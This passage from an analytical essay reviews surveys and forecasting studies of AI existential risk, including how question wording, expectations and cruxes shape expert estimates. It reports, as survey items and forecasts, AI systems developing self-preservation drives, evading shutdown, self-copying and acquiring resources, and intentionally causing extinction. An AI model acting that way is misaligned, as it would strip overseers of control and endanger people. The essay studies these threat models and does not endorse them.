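Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that this experiment invalidates the researchers' median of 5%. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% and felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many researchers wrote 10% or 50%, and Grace thinks it would be strange if those were all confused attempts at a tiny number. The college graduates' answers are a problem for this argument, because their median for extinction from any cause was also 5% and still fell to 1 in 15 million in the experiment.

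Grace's other reasons are stronger. As far as Grace knows, only one experiment has found the effect, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable. If people cut their estimates once they had considered other rare events, researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI should give lower figures than their colleagues. They actually gave similar or somewhat higher ones. (This isn't decisive, since worry may be what led them to think about the subject.)

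Grace and colleagues add that researchers' quantitative training may make them less susceptible to wording than the public. But they would have to be much less susceptible, because even if the new wording lowered their answers by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, their median would drop from 5% to 1 in 20,000. As of Karger's September 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Without that test, the 5% is fair evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but weak evidence of how large the danger is.

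Results vary even when surveys ask the public for percentages. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, reports that Americans gave a median probability of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 2% in the survey of college graduates. The most common answer in the Rethink Priorities survey was about 1%. The two surveys drew on different people, so wording may not explain the gap.

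### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts asks about the arrival of human-level AI in two ways. It asks when machines could outdo human workers at every task, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and when they could do so in every occupation, which it calls "full automation of labour". Both definitions cover what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and exclude jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

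An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task. Yet researchers have predicted that full automation will come decades after HLMI in every survey that included both questions.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
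|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, which rules out some reasons for delay. And before the question on full automation, people had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well choose a later date for the automation of all jobs.

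There is some reason to trust the earlier date more. Researchers in the survey also estimated how far their own areas had come towards human-level performance since they began working in them. At the same rate of progress, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years they gave for HLMI than to the 93 years they gave for full automation. However, reaching human level in one area, such as computer vision, is easier than reaching it in every area.

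The form of the answer also matters, even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts gave some people fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and asked how many years it would take HLMI to reach them. It gave others fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probability at each. The group given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, compared with 34 years for the group given fixed dates. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

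When it announced the 2023 results, AI Impacts noted that the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation had, as always, "got very different answers". The paper's summary reports both dates, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, but a writer can quote only the earlier one to convey urgency or only the later one to reassure people.

These effects distort comparisons over time less, because AI Impacts repeats its wording. Between 2022 and 2023 both dates moved closer, and the date for full automation moved by 48 years. Even the 34 years that people gave when asked about fixed dates is shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. So researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner, although the year they expect remains uncertain.

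Some changes of wording make little difference. In 2023 AI Impacts asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority, and listed examples of such research. Half the respondents saw an extra example about bias. The two halves gave similar answers, and 70% of all respondents said safety research should get more priority.

### What the extinction questions name

All three versions of AI Impacts' extinction question included the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause given and in whether there was a time limit.

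| Cause in the question | Time limit | People | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The medians look contradictory. Disasters caused by people's inability to control AI are a subset of disasters caused by AI advances, so they cannot be more likely, yet their median was twice as high. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent, but random groups of this size should hold much the same opinions.

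The last column shows that the groups were closer than the medians suggest. The median is at least 10% if 51% of a group say 10% or more, but falls below 10% if only 47% do. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the next common answer below 10% is 5%. A difference of four percentage points was therefore enough to double the median, and with groups of this size it could be chance. But the version about control also had the higher median in 2022, so the wording probably has some effect. Mentioning that people lose control may make the disaster easier to imagine. Some people may also have taken the loss of control for granted and estimated only what would follow.

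Adding a 100-year time limit to the question left the median answer at 5% but lowered the share of respondents who gave 10% or more from 47% to 41%. A drop would be expected, because some disasters could happen after the 100 years are up.

Because the phrase about disempowerment also covers futures that people survive, two researchers can both answer 5% and mean different things. One might give extinction a 1% chance and disempowerment without extinction 4%, while the other gives extinction the full 5%. Grace chose the broader wording to include any future that would effectively be the end of humanity, even if some people were still alive. But Grace also notes that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind. "Extinction" might suggest an engineered germ that kills everyone without any AI taking power, while "disempowerment" might suggest an automated government that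 leaves everyone alive.

Respondents also have to interpret the word "similarly". Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people live comfortably but no longer influence how society develops. Respondents would include this future if they considered it almost as bad as extinction, but not if they thought it resembled a pleasant retirement. AI Impacts' other question, about "extremely bad" effects of HLMI, is even less specific because it mentions extinction only as an example.

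The choice of event can change a forecast considerably. In the tournament, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, but the chance of extinction caused by AI by then at only 3%. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. Extinction should get the lower figure regardless of framing, because most disasters that kill a tenth of humanity would leave survivors.

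### "Plausible" and "probable"

Forecasts in words can be as hard to compare as forecasts in numbers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who identified superforecasters, says experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, such phrases let experts avoid committing to a figure that could prove wrong.

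In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), 36% of language researchers agreed that a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was "plausible". People disagree about how likely something must be to count as plausible, whereas "probable" means more likely than not.

The number of researchers who agree that such a catastrophe is plausible can change without any of them changing their mind about AI, because it depends on how likely something must be before they call it plausible. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 40 put the chance of the catastrophe at 0.5%, 24 at 5%, 26 at 20% and 10 at 60%. If they all call something plausible when its chance is at least 1%, 60 will agree. If they set the threshold at 10%, 36 will agree, as in the real survey. Only 10 would agree that the catastrophe was probable.

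Respondents also objected to other parts of the statement in their comments. Some found "all-out nuclear war" far too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder, so Michael and colleagues infer that 36% understates how many researchers are seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. Others objected to "decisions made by AI" because they attribute every such decision to the people who chose the data, the design and the use. Bender makes a similar argument about responsibility. A researcher who holds this view might reject the statement while fearing the same catastrophe.

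Michael and colleagues warn that their results reflect a mix of belief and signalling. A researcher may agree with a statement to show which side they are on, or because they think the field takes the opposite view too much for granted. But the answers do partly reflect people's outlook, since 32% of those who expected their field to have a good effect on the world found the catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not.

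Survey teams can avoid much of this problem by attaching numbers to the answer options. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that automated research would set off an explosion in technological progress, the middle option was "even chance (41-60%)". Respondents may still misjudge the chance, but readers know roughly what probability they meant.

### One top worry and one probability

AI Impacts' 5% is the median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome, while UCL's 3.4% is the share of researchers who named existential risk as their main worry. Both figures could come from the same people. If 1,000 researchers answered both questions, their median estimate could be 5% even if only 34 of them named existential risk as their main worry.

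| Researchers | Their estimate | What they name as their main worry |
|---|---|---|
| 420 | 1% | Jobs, bias, hype |
| 200 | 5% | Misinformation, privacy |
| 280 | 10% | Malicious use, concentration of power |
| 70 | 50% | AI that people cannot control, careless competition |
| 30 | 50% | Human extinction |

The median of the 1,000 estimates is 5%, and the mean is about 9%. In the group, 58% say at least 5%, and 38% say at least 10%. These figures all match AI Impacts' 2023 results for its question about extremely bad outcomes. But only 30 people, or 3%, name extinction first.

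The 280 researchers who say 10% may worry more about a misuse they are certain of, or about a problem they can act on. The 70 who say 50% may fear the same outcome as the remaining 30 but describe its cause instead, so the people sorting the answers put them in a different category.

In the real survey, existential risk and the three categories closest to it account for 10.4% of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues placed another 1.6% under safety, giving the example "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety". Including that category brings the total to 12.0%.

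The 12% total is an upper bound, because it counts an answer once for every category it was put in. If the overlap were as large as possible, the true share would be 4.0%, the size of the largest category, alignment and control. So between 4% and 12% of respondents named a worry of this kind, and the published table does not have enough detail to narrow the range. Someone else might also include the 1.9% who worried about a lack of human oversight, since their fear of handing important decisions to software is close to the start of Kulveit and colleagues' story. That would raise the upper bound to 13.9%. Most researchers still put something else first under any of these groupings, but a reader told "3%" would get a very different impression from one told "up to 12%".

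Asking people for a probability can produce an opinion they did not already have. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a post on the forum LessWrong about existential risk ("xrisk"), describes surveys in which many people gave a probability of extinction, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an existential risk. An open question avoids this problem but reveals only each person's first worry.

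AI Impacts also asked a question that falls between the two, and the results look much more like UCL's. It listed eleven scenarios for the next thirty years and asked how much concern each deserved. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed with 79%, then dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and rulers using AI to control their people, with 73% each. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the share who chose "extreme concern".

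Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario might worry people because it would be disastrous or because it is likely, and the answers don't show which. Even so, respondents in the same survey that produced the 5% median ranked misinformation as a greater concern than a misaligned AI. They do not appear to be a different kind of researcher from UCL's respondents.

They also distinguished between a problem's importance and its urgency. AI Impacts showed some of them Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system may follow people's instructions literally and produce a result they did not want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Asking only about importance would have made them seem more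 concerned than asking only about today's priorities.

### The quarrel over method

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take AI Impacts' 2023 survey. He told Scientific American that he liked some of the questions but that many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich said that almost any result could then support an alarming conclusion.

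He is right that readers can misuse a question that assumes HLMI will exist. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI only a 20% chance of ever existing, and gives extremely bad effects a 5% chance if it does. The survey records 5%, but the researcher's overall estimate of a disaster from HLMI is 1%. But the three extinction questions don't make that assumption, and their median answers were no lower.

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and notes that nobody asks them to justify their predictions. He would rather fund research into each risk and benefit. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted answering the survey because it asks about extinction without saying how it would happen. More detail might not have produced lower estimates, since the one version of the extinction question that named a mechanism, people's inability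 to control AI, had the highest median.

Grace replies that at least one survey should ask researchers whether they believe in existential risk, though it should cover other topics too. According to AI Impacts' FAQ, half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

Margaret Mitchell objected that AI Impacts had left AI ethics conferences out of its survey, including FAccT, which deals with fairness and accountability. Mitchell also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply because they get less email. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes. That answers the objection about junior researchers, but the survey cannot show what people at the ethics conferences would have said.

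O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities reveals little about how uncertain and divided they are. Sociologists of technology have found that the people closest to a technology are often less sure of it than people one step removed. On this view, a survey should ask researchers about their own field and let them describe their concerns in their own words. O'Donovan and colleagues also say that AI Impacts leaves no room for other ways of framing risk. This goes too far, because the eleven scenarios include bias, inequality and loneliness, and AI Impacts reports wide disagreement on almost every question.

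Grace accepts that the estimates are unreliable but thinks guesses are unavoidable. A government that decides whether to rush or regulate a technology is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. Grace would rather it had the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than rely on the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* provides modest evidence that experts forecast no worse than superforecasters, who have a proven record. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But forecasting events within three years is a poor test of anyone's ability to estimate the chance of extinction by 2100.

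Averaging may help less than Grace and colleagues hope. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, reports that the errors in a large set of expert forecasts appear very "fat-tailed", meaning that wildly wrong forecasts are fairly common. In simulations with errors of this kind, the mean may never settle on a stable value, however many forecasts it includes. A few wildly wrong forecasts hardly affect the median, but taking the median doesn't correct for question wording that pushes everyone in the same direction.

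Other critics point to AI Impacts' funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey, and Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Some researchers suspect that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, influenced how AI Impacts framed the questions.

Grace told the magazine that this charge was "probably hard to head off", but said that AI Impacts' staff have varied opinions and that Grace had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against extinction by AI. The AI Impacts FAQ says that funding for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to respondents to raise the response rate, and Grace says it would be odd to spend $100,000 reducing a bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce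 it.

This is a good reply to the charge that AI Impacts slanted its results on purpose. It is a weaker reply to the milder complaint that funders who care about extinction pay for surveys with questions about it. Money may have been easy to find for that reason. The UCL team's interests also influenced its questions. The team studies responsible innovation, and it asked researchers whether companies should need permission to train on people's work and who should be responsible for AI's effects.

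Grace has criticised the UCL survey in turn for its lower response rate, for not reporting efforts to measure non-response bias, and for apparently leaving out a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The UCL team confirms in its 2026 paper that it analysed 4,260 of the 5,318 questionnaires, and says it kept only those whose respondents had ticked a consent box. These points don't show which kind of question is better. A more useful test would ask the same researchers both the probability question and the open question about worries, with half of them answering the probability question first and the other half answering it second.

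## What separates the worried from the unworried

Question wording explains part of the gap between experts, but answers to the same question can still differ a hundredfold. Researchers have looked for the cause in what people have read, what they expect to happen and what they value. The best evidence points to their expectations, mostly about what will happen after 2030.

### Tools or agents

Field built the 2025 survey around objections that AI experts had raised. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from transcripts of 42 interviews, then turned the top nine into statements. The 111 respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

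Respondents who thought future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. They also wanted AGI sooner. Those who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls the two outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

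These are clusters of opinions rather than of respondents, many of whom may hold a mixture. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's summary gives 78%), while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both, which is consistent for someone who thinks the danger is real but exaggerated in the headlines.

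| Statement (average agreement, 1–5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

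Of these five statements, the groups differed least on whether AI will develop drives of its own, and far more on whether people could simply switch it off. However, the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7), so probably only seven of them answered.

### Does reading about the danger make people worry?

Instrumental convergence is the term for the tendency Bengio described, in which systems with very different goals pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. According to the summary of Field's paper, only 21% of respondents had heard of the term. The detailed results show wider familiarity, with 21% knowing it well or fairly well, about 16% knowing a little about it, and 63% having either never heard of it or only heard of it.

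Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the answers. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% is about four people.

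Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But worry could just as well lead people to read about the danger. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship on AI safety, where they would have learned its terms. A single belief could also cause both the scepticism and the unfamiliarity, since a researcher who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to worry about it or to study how to control it. A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations. People can also have an idea without knowing the term for it, since 51% of respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge.

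Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents then rated the nine statements again, and their answers hardly changed. Some gave reasons for rejecting what they had read, including one who complained that the writer had extrapolated naively from a graph.

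If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have had more effect. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people, about 22 per passage, continued past it. A fair test would give sceptics much more time.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration in which the Forecasting Research Institute gave 11 sceptics and 11 worried people eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of its members.

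The sceptics first read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous. In April and May 2023 the participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls every two weeks. On each call they had to summarise the other person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people in a working economy would not count.

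| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the other group. Six of the worried participants had lowered their estimates, but three credited the political response to GPT-4, which had just come out, rather than the sceptics' arguments. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people would survive. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error.

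The two sides had already failed to converge once, in the 2022 tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side materially moved the other. Scholars in other fields who work with their opponents seem to shift a little more. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and most of the rest that it was complicated. However, these are the scholars' own accounts of what happened, while the AI forecasters had to give a number.

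In this project's final survey, each side could list the other's best points in close to the other's own terms, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain why the sceptics were unmoved. However, the sceptics' summary of the worried case left out a worried participant's argument that many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive. This mirrors the sceptics' main argument, that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. Each argument treats one outcome as the default, so the other side has to explain how the world would depart from it.

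The project provides less evidence about the typical AI researcher. Most of the sceptics were forecasters, and Rosenberg and colleagues picked them partly because they could defend low estimates well. People with less settled views might have changed them more.

### Which discoveries would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and everyone made quick forecasts on 33 and spent longer on four. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and how worried they would be if it happened. A good crux had to be reasonably likely as well as important, because an event that would change everyone's mind is of little use if it will almost certainly not happen.

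The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic thought this 1% likely and the median worried participant 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with two people whose disagreement would shrink by a typical amount once they learned the answer.

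| Estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before the answer | If METR finds the abilities | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blake", a sceptic | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| "Yael", worried | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The two will disagree more if METR finds these abilities and less if it doesn't, because Yael will then be less worried. When each result is weighted by how likely the pair thought it was, the expected gap falls from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Other sceptics would react more strongly to a positive finding. Their group's median would rise tenfold, to 1%, which is still far below the worried group's.

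Each side put more weight on people it already trusted. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, among them Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda, would halve their estimates of catastrophe by 2030. If they did, the worried group's median estimate would fall to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Giving more weight to people whose judgement you respect could be sensible, since they may have learned something new. But it also means that evidence can change one group's estimates without affecting the other's.

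Some popular subjects, including economic growth, turned out to be poor cruxes. Faster American economic growth before 2030 would make no difference to the median person in either group. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten participants would be more worried, eight less worried and four unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

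Mathematics was also a poor crux, because neither group expected success there to change its level of worry much. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the worried group's figure. The proofs of 2026 appear to have settled that question early. The median worried participant had expected to be slightly less worried if AI succeeded (20%) than if it failed (about 24%), while success would raise the sceptics' median only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

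### The same fear on a different timetable

Despite their different headline figures, both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically important fields. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

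The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might be the most important and the hardest, as they have been for self-driving cars. Machines might be slow to gain the physical skills needed to control resources. Societies might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive.

The gap shrank when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in people's well-being.

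| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Worried, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(Medians need not add up to 100%.) The sceptics expected nearly as much trouble from AI as the worried group, but mostly beyond the lifetimes of people alive today. Nobody has shown that people can forecast events a thousand years away, as many participants said, so the table is better evidence of how the participants think than of what will happen.

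The two groups also disagreed more about some causes of extinction than others. The median worried participant put the chance that an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 at 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For extinction caused by people who misuse AI, the figures were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17.

The Forecasting Research Institute traces part of the disagreement to general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The worried group also had more confidence in theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter on the institute's summary pointed out that this confidence reflects a difference in outlook only if the group reasons the same way about other subjects. Another thought it might come from the position the group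 was defending. Sceptics can point to the historical record, but anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen.

### Sorting arguments by computer

The forecasters' project took 22 people months. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to build a similar map from arguments people had already made in public. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the figures here come from the September 2026 revision.

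Koçak and colleagues used interviews from almost every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. The guests, who include scientists and company heads, talk for two or three hours. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest said about the risks of AI, then broke it down into conclusions and supporting premises. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared their work and wrote the final version. The models also added unstated premises that a guest's argument needed.

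Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 were optimistic and 16 were neutral. The models compared nearly every possible pair of a pessimistic and an optimistic conclusion, even though most of the guests had never debated each other. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. For these pairs, the models looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two people settled their other differences.

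LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treated extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about how fast AI would advance and whether anyone could recover from a failure. LeCun argued that superintelligence would emerge gradually, that defences have always followed new technologies, and that personal AI assistants would block manipulation much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require hugely complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug while the system kept modifying itself.

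| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AI systems can contain the damage from bad ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | No complex software has stayed free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | Permanent control amounts to perpetual motion | About 5% | About 4% |

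About 66% of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and about 15% concerned values or definitions. But when the topic was AI companions, a third concerned values, so the method was at least able to detect such disagreements. For example, one guest said that chatbots measurably reduce loneliness. Another did not dispute the measurements but doubted that comfort from a machine was the right thing to measure.

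However, one host chose the podcast's guests, and some come from outside the field, so they are not a representative sample of AI researchers. The thousands of disagreements also come from fewer than 200 conclusions, so one guest's unusual argument can appear in dozens of pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this repetition when they calculated their margins of error.

The models' judgement is harder to check. Guests left 42.5% of their value premises unsaid, compared with 9% of their factual ones, so the models had to guess much of what people valued. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they were checking whether the models had broken down the arguments properly, which is easier than deciding whether two strangers are really disagreeing about a cause or a value.

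The method compares people who reached opposite conclusions on the same topic, so it could also miss an important disagreement about values. Whittaker complains that people pay attention to danger only once it threatens the privileged, and she could say this without taking a position on how likely extinction is. The finding therefore applies much more to arguments about whether AI might destroy humanity than to arguments about which harms deserve attention first.

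Koçak and colleagues cite the forecasters' project as independent support. This is only partly fair, because the project's questions were about probabilities, which gave moral disagreements little chance to appear. The sceptics' comments are better evidence. Many sceptics considered their own low estimates worryingly high, and one said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

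### Expecting AGI and fearing it

Researchers who think AGI will never exist have little reason to fear it. In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, who seem more concerned that other people expect AGI.

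The link is real but weak, since about 95% of the believers in AGI named some other worry. Believers were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Expecting AI to be powerful apparently makes some people afraid and others impatient. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that their test shows a difference between the groups, not its cause. For example, reading about the dangers of AGI might lead someone to expect it.

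Both groups in the forecasters' project expected very capable AI by 2100 and gave it nearly the same probability, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold. They disagreed about how such AI would behave and what people would do about it.

### Cruxes that both sides could accept

Worried and unworried experts could both accept the questions below as a fair account of what divides them, though they would expect different answers. A fair question should not assume that AI will be dangerous or that people will stay in charge.

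1. Once AI can do most AI research, will it far surpass people within a few years, or will slow experiments and scarce computing power stretch the change over decades?
2. Will the training methods that developers actually use give very capable systems aims that people can live with, including in situations the training did not cover?
3. If a system has dangerous aims, will tests or small accidents reveal them before it can do damage that nobody can repair?
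4. Can people, with help from other AI systems, restrict or shut down a system that is more capable than they are?
5. When warnings appear, will companies and governments act on them in time, even if acting means falling behind a rival?
6. If AI causes a disaster that kills a large part of humanity, will the survivors be able to rebuild and remain in control?

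## What the record of fraud, persuasion and hacking shows

In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues listed fraud, manipulation and cyberattacks as risks from language models that they anticipated but had not yet observed. Researchers and officials have now measured all three. Their figures show how far some near-term harms have grown towards a societal scale, but not whether people could shut down a system more capable than themselves.

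### Fraud is growing, but AI explains little of the recorded rise

Chatbots could let one criminal run many scams at once, and reported losses are rising. The FBI recorded $20.9 billion in losses in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million*. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, recorded about $16 billion, a record high and an increase of about 25%. The two totals may overlap, because the FTC also collects reports from other government agencies. Full-year figures for 2026 will not appear until next year.

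Complaints that mentioned AI account for $893 million of the FBI's total. The bureau did not count them separately before, so nobody knows how much of that sum was new in 2025. Even if all of it was new, it would explain only about a fifth of the $4.3 billion increase.

The average loss per AI-linked complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. AI may make scams more damaging, but the mix of crimes could also explain the difference. Investment scams are costly with or without AI, and they accounted for $632 million of the AI-linked losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

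The FBI's AI count may be too low, but it could also overstate AI's effect, since a scammer may use a chatbot to write an email that would have worked without one. Other things have changed too, including the use of cryptocurrency, which is hard to recover once a victim has sent it. Cryptocurrency featured in $11.4 billion of reported losses, nearly thirteen times the AI-linked amount.

That figure comes from the Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), which also tries to correct for victims who don't report. It puts the true loss in 2025 at $148.2 billion, or $1,009 per household, and the AI-enabled part at $6.3 billion. Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's figures, so AI's share stays at about 4%. The correction therefore accounts for victims who don't report, but apparently not for those who report a scam without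 noticing that it involved AI. Such corrections are also rough. An earlier FTC estimate put one year's losses at $196 billion, according to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*.

If the federation's estimate is roughly right, online crime already costs Americans more than $100 billion a year, the threshold that Saeri and colleagues used for a catastrophe. The losses that anyone can link to AI are far below that threshold.

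Researchers who prioritize present harms can point to thousands of identifiable victims. Those who see AI as a normal technology can answer that AI-enabled fraud is an old crime committed with a new tool, and that existing agencies can respond to it. But those agencies are stretched. Consumers sent the FTC 3 million fraud reports, while the agency brought 40 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2025, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026).

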